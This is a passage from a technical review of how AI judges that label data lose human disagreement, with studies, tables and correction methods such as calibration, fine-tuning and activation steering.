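The human data in this experiment are partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about which other labels people would have accepted. For developers who have only forced choices, they recommend starting with KL divergence with the human distribution, which ranks judges in the same order as the log score. Selecting judges this way worked nearly as well as using response sets, as long as the assumed chance that someone who picked the negative label would also accept the positive one stayed below about 20% to 30%. Collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items recovered most of the remaining benefit.

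### More items or more raters

Measuring a split requires several votes per item, so a fixed budget covers fewer items. With too few votes, even a perfect judge looks inaccurate. If people split 60/40 and the judge reports exactly 60/40, the average total variation distance between its report and the observed votes is 0.23 with three raters, 0.17 with five, and 0.04 with a hundred. With only one rater it is 0.48, while the modal judge, which always gives the majority label, scores 0.40, so the measure wrongly ranks the modal judge above the perfect one.

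Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this trade-off using distributions fitted to real datasets. One simulated model answered exactly as the human population would. The other followed a distribution with some random noise mixed in. The team varied the total number of human labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and tested whether each measure could reliably tell the two models apart. With 30% noise, the smallest budgets that worked were these:

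| Dataset | Accuracy: human labels | Accuracy: best raters per item | Total variation: human labels | Total variation: best raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Accuracy compares models better when the labels cover more items, and adding raters per item can even make it less useful. In a simulation of the toxicity data with 2,500 labels and 20% noise, the faithful model had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one rater per item, but in only 23% with 250 raters. More votes make the majority label more stable for people and for both models, so the noisy model catches up because its most common answers are usually right, even though its distribution is still wrong.

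Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the customary three to five raters per item are often too few, that developers often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough. At 120 labels per item, however, 1,000 labels cover only eight comments. Eight may be enough in a simulation where the noise affects every item similarly, but they would hardly represent the range of things people find toxic. The best number of raters also depends on the statistical method. When the team looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest difference between models, five to seven raters per item were best for total variation on these three datasets. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their recommendations by collecting new human data.

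A developer who only wants to rank judges needs just one human label per item, provided that the raters are a random sample and there are many items, because the log score is on average lowest for the judge with the right probabilities. But with one label per item, the developer cannot tell how much of the score comes from genuine disagreement, or which items divide people. Kohli found that models kept getting better at identifying divisive items until they had training labels from about 20 to 50 people per item. Their overall fit, measured by KL divergence, was close to its best with about 10. MultiPref has only four annotators per pair, fewer than either figure.

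### When the test labels come from the same process

These problems compound when a model becomes the next labeler. Suppose that successive judges, starting from the sampling judge, give the majority answer on the 300 divided items with the following probabilities:

| Chance of majority answer on divided items | Majority-label accuracy | Agreement with a random person | Minority answers recorded | Average total variation |
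|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88.0% | 85.6% | 120 | 0 |
| 80% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 60 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 98.5% | 87.7% | 15 | 0.105 |
| 100% | 100% | 88.0% | 0 | 0.12 |

A developer who tracks only majority-label accuracy and agreement with a random person sees scores improve every round. Keeping whichever judge scores highest then contributes to the loss of disagreement. Using a panel of three people for each test label makes the majority less certain, but the modal judge would still score higher, averaging 89.4% compared with 85.9% for the sampling judge.

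Some developers also remove divided items from their test sets, as Nvidia did with its training data. Only the 700 unanimous items would then remain, and every judge in the table would score 100%, even if minority judgments had disappeared completely.

When an older AI judge writes the test labels, a new model scores higher by copying that judge. Suppose the old judge chose the minority answer on 60 of the 300 divided items, and its choices became the test labels. A new model that repeats all of the old judge's choices scores 100%. A model that matches the human majority on every item scores 94%, and the sampling judge scores 86.8%. If the developer then uses the new model to label the next test set, any answers it inherited from the old judge will count as correct.

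A panel of models offers less protection than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label 1,000 ChaosNLI items, and counted an error whenever a model's answer differed from the majority of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between two judges' errors)

where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this is 2.18. All nine differed from the human majority on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have done so 99.99% of the time. Some of those 51 answers may be reasonable minority judgments rather than mistakes. A unanimous panel would still record them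 as the only answer, and the majority of people would become the ones whose view is missing.

More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.56 among high-accuracy frontier models, which made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Combining them with open-weight models gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes of the mixtures tested. But a more accurate majority vote still leaves out the minority. To track that loss over several rounds, a developer needs to compare each new judge's probabilities with a set of individual human votes that no judge has relabeled.

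## Whether AI judges reproduce the spread of human opinion

Researchers have compared AI judges with individual human votes on moral dilemmas, hate speech, chatbot answers and other material. The judges usually come close to the share of people who chose each answer when people agree, but miss it by a wide margin when people are divided. However, newer studies find that models are often uncertain, or disagree with one another, about the same items that divide people.

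### How far judges are from the human split

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) takes its dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The team collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, along with the replies. Language models train on Reddit and might have memorized the posts, so the team had GPT-4o mini rewrite each dilemma in neutral language. They kept only the 7.2% that the model failed to identify as coming from the forum in all three attempts. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma, on whether the behavior was acceptable.

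The team asked ten models about each dilemma, querying each model once for every human judgment of that dilemma. They measured the difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers, which for two labels equals the total variation distance. The difference averaged 0.25 for the GPT models, which included GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini, and 0.28 for the Claude models. Models from the Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen families did worse.

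The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. Near an even split, the average gap between the GPT models and people rose to about 0.34. With 32 answers each from people and the model, even a perfect judge would be off by about 0.10 through chance alone, and a judge that always gave the same answer would be off by about 0.50. The GPT models were closer to the judge that always gave the same answer. On these dilemmas, even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually that the behavior was acceptable. Telling them to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender did not help.

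Some of the gap may come from the study's design. People judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings that may have left out details that mattered. The commenters also chose to reply and could read earlier replies, so their split does not represent the general public's. Neither problem explains why a model would keep giving the same verdict on a dilemma that it could reasonably judge either way.

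The models' reasons were narrower too. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values that people and models mentioned in their explanations, and grouped them into 60 types. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same on both lists. The models repeated these common values and left out most of the others. A developer who stores a judge's explanations along with its labels would therefore lose uncommon reasons as well as minority verdicts.

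In this experiment, the team asked models the same question repeatedly and measured their answers. The models might have come closer to the human shares if the team had instead asked them to estimate the split, as Ni and colleagues did with other models.

Ni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reasoning helps. Their 60 setups combined three kinds of reasoning, five model sizes, two ways of asking, and prompts with or without labeled examples. They tested these on five datasets: one on hate speech, three on emotions, and HelpSteer2. From each dataset they took 1,000 random items and 200 high-variance ones. On the high-variance items, at least two annotators had dissented and the minority share was between a third and a half, as in the 60/40 job question.

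The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller related models, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek built R1 through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The researchers paired each reasoning model with an ordinary chat model built on the same base model. They also tested the chat models with and without chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers.

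| Comparison | Closer to human shares, random items | Closer to human shares, high-variance items | Better at predicting the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model beats chat model | 62% | 18% | 36% |
| Chat model with chain-of-thought beats chat model without | 72% | 70% | 66% |

The reasoning models had a modest advantage on the random items, many of which people agree on. On items that divide people, they lost 82% of the comparisons, and making them reason for longer brought no significant improvement.

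Chain-of-thought helped the chat models, so writing out reasons does not by itself make a model ignore disagreement. Ni prompted the models to consider why annotators might disagree. In *Constitutional AI*, the feedback model instead reasoned about which response to choose, and writing out that reasoning pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with a single correct answer is the cause. Their comparison supports this but can't isolate the effect, because the smaller reasoning models learned by imitating R1's written reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning, and the paired models differ in other parts of their training. Including five labeled examples in the prompt usually improved predictions for hate speech, but for HelpSteer2 it moved the predicted shares further from the human ones in every comparison.

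### Picking a winner on divided pairs

Preference pipelines usually ask a judge for a choice, not a proportion. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens to divided pairs under the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, which allows the judge to call a tie. They counted how often it named a winner instead:

| How people judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
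| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Annotators disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner less often when people saw little difference between the responses. When people strongly preferred different responses, it picked a winner at least as often as when they agreed. Picking a winner may still be right for a divided pair, since three of four annotators may have preferred that response, but the judge's labels alone don't show that the fourth preferred the other one.

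Reward models were no better at identifying pairs of responses on which people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small difference between two responses' scores predicts disagreement. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen pair on which people disagree has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen pair on which they agree. Guessing gives 0.5. An earlier Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.494, and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored 0.400. The team also trained standard reward models, which give each response a single score, and these stayed below 0.5 even when trained on every annotator's vote. Dropping pairs with close scores, as some pipelines do, is therefore a poor way to find the contested ones.

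The judge in this experiment had consistent leanings on divided pairs. If it had chosen sides at random, a large dataset would still contain plenty of labels for each side. When annotators disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it favored one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time and the other 12%. A refusal that plainly said the model could not comply won 22% of its comparisons and lost 71%.

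The team found another leaning when it scored responses to underspecified prompts from a separate dataset. Responses that covered several readings of the request averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Both are reasonable ways to handle an ambiguous request, but training on these scores would favor covering several readings.

A developer might try to remove such leanings by telling the judge what to value. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested this with 10,794 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They selected creative and everyday requests without a technically correct answer. Two other people reviewed 50 of the pairs and considered both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. For every pair, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that would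 favor the first answer and another that would favor the second. An AI judge then received one set and had to pick the answer that fit it.

GPT-4.1 was right 95.7% of the time when the criteria favored the answer the user had chosen, and 89.3% of the time when they favored the one the user had rejected. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 83.3%, so its error rate more than tripled. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 90.3% to 85.2%.

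Jia and colleagues conclude that the judges had learned the crowd's preferences and could not fully disregard them. However, each label records only one user's choice, so a rejected answer is not always the one most people would reject. GPT-4o might also have written poor criteria for weaker answers. But a 4-billion-parameter model that the team trained for this task scored 97.0% on the chosen side and 97.5% on the rejected side, which suggests that both sets of criteria identified the intended answer well enough.

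Models from 2026 show a similar pull toward the majority in a legal setting. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 110 divided US Supreme Court cases: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, three versions of Qwen3.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model read the facts of a case and a profile of one unnamed justice's legal philosophy, then predicted how that justice would answer the main legal question.

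With profiles, the models were right 82.9% of the time for justices on the winning side and 40.6% for dissenters. Without a profile, they gave the Court's answer 90.9% of the time, so they would have been right about dissenters in 9.1% of cases. The profiles helped, but eight of the ten models still assigned dissenters the majority's answer more often than the dissenters' own. The training data probably included coverage of many of these rulings, so the models may have favored the majority's answer partly because they had memorized the outcomes.

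### Labels for unclear cases

Another way to handle doubt is to give the judge a label for it. This can create a new modal answer that hides minority labels. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. The instructions said to choose "Other" for an unclear topic, "Neutral" for an unclear sentiment, and "No" when in doubt about hate or sarcasm. Human annotators labeled 500 of the comments under the same instructions. The last column gives the entropy of each labeler's sentiment labels across all 500 comments:

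| Labeler | Other | Neutral | Negative | Positive | Hateful | Sarcastic | Sentiment entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 291 | 316 | 90 | 94 | 46 | 35 | 1.32 |
| ChatGPT | 427 | 446 | 23 | 31 | 9 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Gemini | 390 | 460 | 29 | 11 | 11 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Grok | 441 | 470 | 19 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 0.38 |
| Claude | 169 | 173 | 231 | 96 | 26 | 33 | 1.50 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok labeled "Neutral" most of the comments that people had labeled positive or negative, and called far fewer comments hateful or sarcastic than people did. Claude, by contrast, used "Neutral" and "Other" much less than people did, and labeled more than twice as many comments negative. Its sentiment labels were more spread out than people's, but its most common label was "Negative", while people's was "Neutral". Like the other three models, Claude labeled fewer comments hateful than people did.

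The entropies measure how evenly the labels are spread across the dataset; they don't measure disagreement over any one comment. A model trained on Grok's labels would have 30 comments labeled positive or negative to learn from, compared with 184 in the human labels.

Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions, which push an unsure annotator toward a fallback label. Human annotators had the same instructions but used fallback labels less often than three of the models did, so the instructions can't be the whole cause. Running the models without those instructions would show how much they contributed.

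The models' raw agreement was again misleading. On a larger sample that all four labeled, they unanimously answered "No" to sarcasm for about 96% of comments. But their agreement after correcting for chance was practically zero (−0.001), and they never all labeled the same comment sarcastic.

### Models hesitate where people disagree

In other studies, models' uncertainty followed human disagreement quite closely. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labeling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns fiscal policy or uses moral rhetoric. Each task had 100 texts. The three researchers labeled them all without discussing difficult cases, and 13 models labeled them using the same written rules. The models ranged from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 2026).

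Disagreement among the models was measured as 2p(1 − p), twice the variance, which reaches 0.5 at an even split. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three people agreed and 0.250 where they did not. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Running a single model several times could also identify difficult texts, though how well this worked varied by model.

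The legal study found the same pattern in newer models. Three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about each of 220 judicial opinions, such as whether its author relied more on a law's text or on its purpose. For each question, they could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". All ten models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split 2–1 than when they agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers.

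In the last group, where all three people gave different answers, one of them must have chosen "hard to say". The models may therefore have matched that person's doubt instead of detecting a clash between the other two. For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch with an annotator was still answering "hard to say" when the person had taken a side. The other three, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models, more often chose the opposite side.

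Nakamura and colleagues argue that people and models struggle with the same texts because the texts or the labeling rules are ambiguous. For one task, which asked whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, they rewrote the rules to cover difficult cases. Chance-corrected agreement among the three human labelers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several recent models and the labelers reached 0.54 to 0.64.

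Clearer rules can settle an ambiguous item in this way, but they could settle a contested one only by favoring one side. The political science tasks involved identifying what a text contains, whereas the Reddit dilemmas involved approving or disapproving of someone's behavior. That difference probably helps explain why the two studies reach such different conclusions. Another possible reason is that the human coders in the political science study were three doctoral students at one university, who may share more assumptions than Reddit's commenters.

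### Spotting a contested item without knowing the split

An AI judge can flag contested items just by being less certain about them than about other items, but to report how human opinion splits, it must correctly estimate what share of people hold each view.

Suppose 11 of 13 models choose A on the job question and 2 choose B. Their disagreement score is 0.26, close to the average that Nakamura and colleagues found for texts that divided people, so a developer could tell that the question is probably contested. But only 15% of the models chose B, while 40% of people prefer it. The score would also be the same if 11 models had chosen B and 2 had chosen A.

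The reasoning models that Ni and colleagues tested were not significantly worse than chat models at ranking random items by how much they divided people. But they were far worse at estimating what share of people chose each label on the items that divided people most.

Predicting whether people will disagree requires different knowledge from predicting how they will split. Vague wording, a sensitive subject or two answers of similar quality can all suggest disagreement, but the size of the split also depends on who the people are. Annotators who have recently lost a job might prefer the list of questions, while those who have just moved successfully might prefer the recommendation. The prompt would be the same for both groups, so a judge given no other information about them has no basis for predicting a different split for each.

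An answer of "hard to say" gives the developer even less information, because it doesn't estimate what share of people would choose each label. It can still help the developer choose which items people should review, which is how Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models. Deleting those items instead would remove the disagreement that the judge detected from the data.

### What a larger panel adds

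Since one judge tends to settle on one answer, a developer might combine several judges and treat their votes as a label distribution. This helped only a little with the Reddit dilemmas. When Russo and colleagues pooled their models, the average gap fell to 0.22, from 0.25 for the GPT models alone. For dilemmas near an even split, it was still about 0.30.

AI judges on a panel do disagree with one another. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Llama 4, judge 50,013 pairs of responses. On average, two judges chose the same winner 74% of the time. The team also asked the judges which response had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or detail. After excluding two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses, the team found that judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9%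 of these comparisons.

Much of the disagreement between AI judges comes from how they weigh each quality of an answer. In one example, 19 judges split 11–8 over two answers about home workouts, though all 19 considered the same answer more specific. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. Each judge's weights stay stable when estimated from different parts of the data. Judges agree less about factual accuracy, and those who chose different winners agreed on it only 64.2% of the time.

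AI judges' disagreement over priorities resembles human disagreement on contested items. But the share of judges on each side depends on which models the developer includes in the panel, so if eight of 19 judges favor brevity, it does not follow that 42% of people do.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would match the full human distribution of labels as closely as the panel of models did. The results for the three parts were 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. For a separate set of toxic comments, labeled by a partly different panel of 32 models, the figure was 1.5.

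Like the nine judges in Kohli's study, these 32 models shared many of their errors. Li and colleagues project that doubling the ChaosNLI panel to 64 similar models would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 of a person. Each model gave a single label per item, and asking for proportions instead might have matched the human split better. But with single labels, four people per item, as in MultiPref, would have described that split better than the 32 models did on all three tasks.

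## Training a judge to report the spread of human answers

A developer who has several human labels for some items can use them to improve a judge's estimates of the spread of human answers on the rest. The labels can guide changes to the judge's weights, output, internal activations or prompt. If the method works, the judge reports about 60/40 on items like the job question even when nobody has labeled them.

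### Fine-tuning on human shares

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, adjust a judge's weights to bring the probabilities it gives the labels, q, closer to the human shares, p. Their main training objective is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(label k) × log [p(label k) / q(label k)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows quickly when the judge gives little probability to a label that many people chose. On the job question, a judge that gives 95% probability to A has a divergence of 0.80 bits.

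KL divergence makes up 80% of the training loss. The other 20% rewards the judge for putting probability on the majority label, which the team found made training more stable. This second part also shifts probability away from minority answers. On the job question, the combined loss is lowest when the judge gives A 68% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%) instead of the human share of 60%. Without the majority term, Qwen2.5 came about as close to the human shares, but Llama 3.1 did worse.

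The team also had to account for small panels. If three of five annotators choose A, the population might split 80/20 or 45/55. Before each update, the training program therefore searches for the distribution near the recorded shares that the current model fits worst, and uses it as the target. At the strongest setting, the target for a two-label item can move by up to 18 percentage points. If the model gives A a 95% probability, the target moves below 60%, which increases the penalty for overconfidence.

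Chen and colleagues held back a fifth of each dataset for testing. On MNLI, an inference dataset with five annotators per item, Qwen2.5's divergence was 1.77 before training, 0.74 after training on majority labels and 0.23 after training on human shares. Both trained versions matched the majority label on about 89% of items, so accuracy would not have revealed the difference. On chatbot comparisons from MT-Bench, the three figures were 3.36, 0.83 and 0.68. Some of those comparisons have only one human vote, which always looks unanimous, so they provide less information about disagreement.

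Even with only one vote per item, a judge can learn how human answers split if there are many similar items. *Judging with Confidence* trains a judge to output a probability p that one answer is better. The judge's reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the item's single labeler agreed and 0 otherwise. On the job question, an output of 60% gets an average reward of 0.76, the highest possible, while an output of 100% gets 0.60.

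The team trained Gemma 2 9B this way on 50,000 prompts with one label each, and used ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. The mean squared error of the predicted shares was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten, compared with 0.116 for the original model's probabilities. Since the training method changed too, the extra prompts may not explain the whole difference. The labels also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the judge learned the spread of one AI model's answers. The team's tests against human votes measured only agreement with the majority.

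### Correcting the output of a frozen judge

A developer who can't change a judge's weights can still correct its probabilities afterwards. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the judge's log-odds by the same number on every item. Turning 95% into 60% requires dividing by about 7.3. But that also turns 99.9% into 72%, so a question on which everyone agrees would look divided.

With two labels, temperature scaling never changes which items the judge is most sure about. Kohli found that it changes almost nothing in this respect with three labels. It lowered the KL divergence of a model trained on majority labels from 0.226 to 0.212, but the correlation between the model's entropy and people's barely moved, from 0.487 to 0.491. Training on the share of people who chose each label gave a lower divergence, 0.136, and a higher correlation.

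Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It reweights the log-probabilities of all the labels and adds an offset for each one, so it can also correct a judge that uses one label too often. *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues, 2026) proposes another correction. According to *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026), this method sorts items into three groups by the entropy of the judge's distribution. A small neural network for each group then learns to convert the judge's probabilities into the share of people who choose each label. The method needs only the judge's stated probabilities, so it can work with a commercial model. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes a statistical correction that also works through any model's public interface and needs only a small set of human labels.

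Temperature scaling, Dirichlet calibration and Steindl's networks use only the judge's output. If a judge gives answer A a 95% probability on two items, these methods apply the same correction to both, even if people are unanimous on one and split 60/40 on the other.

### Shifting the judge's activations

Lyu and colleagues use information from inside the judge to tell such items apart. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Their method first runs the judge normally and saves its activations at one layer along with its original scores for each label. A small trained formula uses both to calculate a shift:

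new activations = old activations + α × V × a

V contains a few directions, usually eight, shared by all items. The formula sets a, which is how far to move along each direction for this item, and α sets the overall strength. The remaining layers then rerun on the new activations to produce the corrected probabilities.

Training changes only the directions and the formula, which total at most 115,000 numbers, compared with 10.1 million in the fine-tuning version that the team tested. For rating scales, training uses the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative shares and so penalizes predicting one star more than predicting four when people gave five. The method needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges.

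The team compared the methods on 14 tests with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. The main measure was Jensen–Shannon distance, which averages the KL divergences of the human and judge distributions from their midpoint and takes the square root. The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 0.83. A judge that assigned 100% to A on the job question would score 0.40. The last two columns show ranked probability scores on seven tests with five-point ratings. Lower scores are better throughout.

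| Method | Distance, all 14 tests | Distance, ChaosNLI | Score, trained on the same test | Score, trained on another test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched judge | 0.565 | 0.371 | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.220 | – | 0.825 |
| Steindl's three networks | 0.396 | 0.221 | – | – |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.214 | 0.489 | 0.732 |
| Shifted activations | 0.352 | 0.198 | 0.473 | 0.850 |
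| Fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | 0.338 | 0.184 | 0.450 | 0.786 |

Lyu and colleagues had to rebuild both the fine-tuning method and Steindl's method from the papers that described them. For Steindl's, they used the judge's internal probabilities instead of the probabilities written in its output. The table shows the better of the two versions they tried.

Shifting activations beat every output correction on 13 of the 14 tests, but Dirichlet calibration achieved 88% of the average gain from shifting activations. Some of the largest gains came on tests where nearly everyone gives the same rating. For the factual consistency of news summaries, about 85% of ratings are a 5, and Dirichlet calibration cut the distance from 0.772 to 0.209. A correction can get much of that gain by learning that most ratings are a 5, without learning which summaries people disagree about.

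Most of the tests also have only about three human ratings per item, so even a perfect judge would not score 0. On an item with a true 60/40 split, a perfect judge's average distance from three votes would be 0.20. ChaosNLI is a stronger test because each item has 100 votes. Shifting activations cut the distance on ChaosNLI by nearly half after training on about 18,000 other items with five labels each.

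To see how much a shift could help, the team also calculated one for each test item from that item's own human ratings. This lowered the average distance to 0.179. Some of the extra improvement comes from matching chance variation in a small number of votes, but the result shows that a change at one layer can correct much of the error. Predicting the right shift for an item without human ratings is harder.

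### From new items to new tasks

The gains on new items shrank when the task changed. When Lyu and colleagues trained a correction on one test and applied it to another, Dirichlet calibration kept 60% of its gain, fine-tuning 48% and activation shifts 39%. Activation shifts trained on chatbot ratings from HelpSteer2 made several ratings of news summaries worse than with no correction. Dirichlet calibration is the simplest of the three methods, and perhaps it carried over best because it had learned less about any particular kind of item.

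A developer would therefore need human ratings for each new kind of question, though possibly not many. With 100 training items, Dirichlet calibration came within 0.011 of its full-data score on all three tests where the team tried it. The team also kept a full set of human-labeled validation items, so the total number of labeled items was higher than 100. With 1,000 items from a sentiment test, fine-tuning scored 0.451, compared with 0.482 for shifted activations and 0.491 for Dirichlet calibration (lower is better).

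### Prompting with sampled values

Russo and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the model. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, estimates a separate distribution for each topic over 60 values that the team had found in Reddit users' reasons. For each answer, they drew a few values from the topic's distribution, gave each a weight, and told the model to judge the dilemma by this profile. A profile that stresses autonomy might lead the model to accept behavior that it would reject under one that stresses honesty.

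The average gap between the human and model shares fell from 22 percentage points, for a panel of untouched models, to 8, which the team reports as a 64.3% improvement. On the dilemmas that divided people most, it fell from 31 points to 5. The values mentioned in the model's reasons also became more varied. Their entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 13.1%, from 0.46 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 for people. The same procedure brought no improvement when it used six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, so the detailed list of values seems to matter.

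These gaps are surprisingly small. With independent draws, chance alone would put even a perfect judge off by about 8 points on average and 10 points on evenly divided dilemmas, so a gap of 5 is smaller than expected. The team also built its profiles from all the human reasons in the dataset, including those for the test dilemmas. The method needs testing on dilemmas that were not used to build the profiles. To apply it to another task, a developer would have to collect people's reasons as well as their votes.

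### Which items deserve expert labels

Even after these adjustments, a judge can be uncertain because people disagree or because it lacks information about what people think. More human labels can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two by treating the judge's prediction as equivalent to some number of human votes.

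Suppose the judge predicts a 60/40 split between A and B on two questions, and its prediction counts as five votes. Nobody has voted on the first question, so one vote for B would lower the estimate for A from 60% (3/5) to 50% (3/6). On the second question, 100 people have already split 60/40, and another vote for B would lower the estimate only from 60% to 59.4%. Both estimates have an entropy of 0.97 bits, so a developer who sends the most uncertain items to experts would rank them equally, even though another label would help much more on the first.

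In Lail's formula, the entropy of the current estimate is the sum of two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + expected information from one more label

The second part measures how reliable a judge's prediction is by estimating how many human votes it is worth. The method bases this estimate on how well earlier predictions matched human labels and on features such as how closely the item resembles ones that people have already labeled.

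Lail first tested this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of the dice, some more informative than others, and predicted how they would land. The estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the actual error, but at only 0.08 with how evenly the die's outcomes were spread. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the bias, but only 15 when the description was so informative that the predictions were almost exact.

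On ChaosNLI, each item started with between zero and ten human labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the items for more. Lail added up how much closer the new labels brought the estimates to the human shares:

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Greatest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest human labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Greatest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

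Choosing the most uncertain items was no better than choosing at random, because it used labels on questions where people would keep disagreeing. But simply choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as Lail's model. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the items, so little besides the label counts distinguished them for the model. Lail's planned main comparison, which used a related score, was inconclusive. The advantage over choosing by total uncertainty was also unclear when the rules chose fewer items.

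Even the simple rule would improve on relabeling pipelines like Skywork's, which can treat a minority label as a suspected error. If enough people have already voted on an item, a developer can record the split in their votes instead of asking an AI judge to choose one answer.

### After the first labeling pass

All of these experiments score a single labeling pass. *Judging with Confidence* and the studies by Chen, Lyu, Russo, Lail and their colleagues compare a judge's answers with a set of target labels. None of these studies trains a new model on the corrected labels to see whether it still reports the spread of human answers.

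Some of the gain may disappear when the judge is replaced, because a correction fits one judge and its successor may make different mistakes. For example, the temperature that turns an overconfident judge's 95% into 60% would turn a well-calibrated successor's 60% into 51%. The developer would have to fit a new correction, using human votes that no judge has relabeled.

Fine-tuning changes the judge itself, but Chen's loss slightly favors the majority label in each round of training. If the first judge learns to report a 68/32 split on the job question, and the developer trains the next judge on that output with the same loss, the next judge scores best by reporting 74/26.

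The format of the labels may matter even more. If the developer records only the most probable answer, a judge that has learned to report 60% for A produces the same label, "A preferred", as one that still reports 95%.

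## Hard, sampled and soft labels over several rounds

Suppose 60% of people prefer A on the job question, and an AI judge gives A a probability of 60%. The judge has the split right, so any later loss of disagreement comes from how developers record its answer and train the next model. They can record the most probable answer (a hard label), draw answers at random according to the probabilities (sampled labels), or keep the probabilities (a soft label).

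The calculations below are illustrations, not measurements. They make three simplifying assumptions: each new model reproduces the recorded shares exactly, what it learns about one item doesn't affect any other, and nobody adds new human labels.

### One item, copied exactly

When judgments split 60/40 in favor of A, a hard label records only "A preferred". The next model and every model after it give A 100%, so no later round can restore the minority's 40%.

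With sampled labels, the developer draws k labels from the judge, and the next model learns what share of them are A. If the current probability is p and the next one is p′, then

average of p′ = p

variance of p′ around that average = p(1 − p)/k

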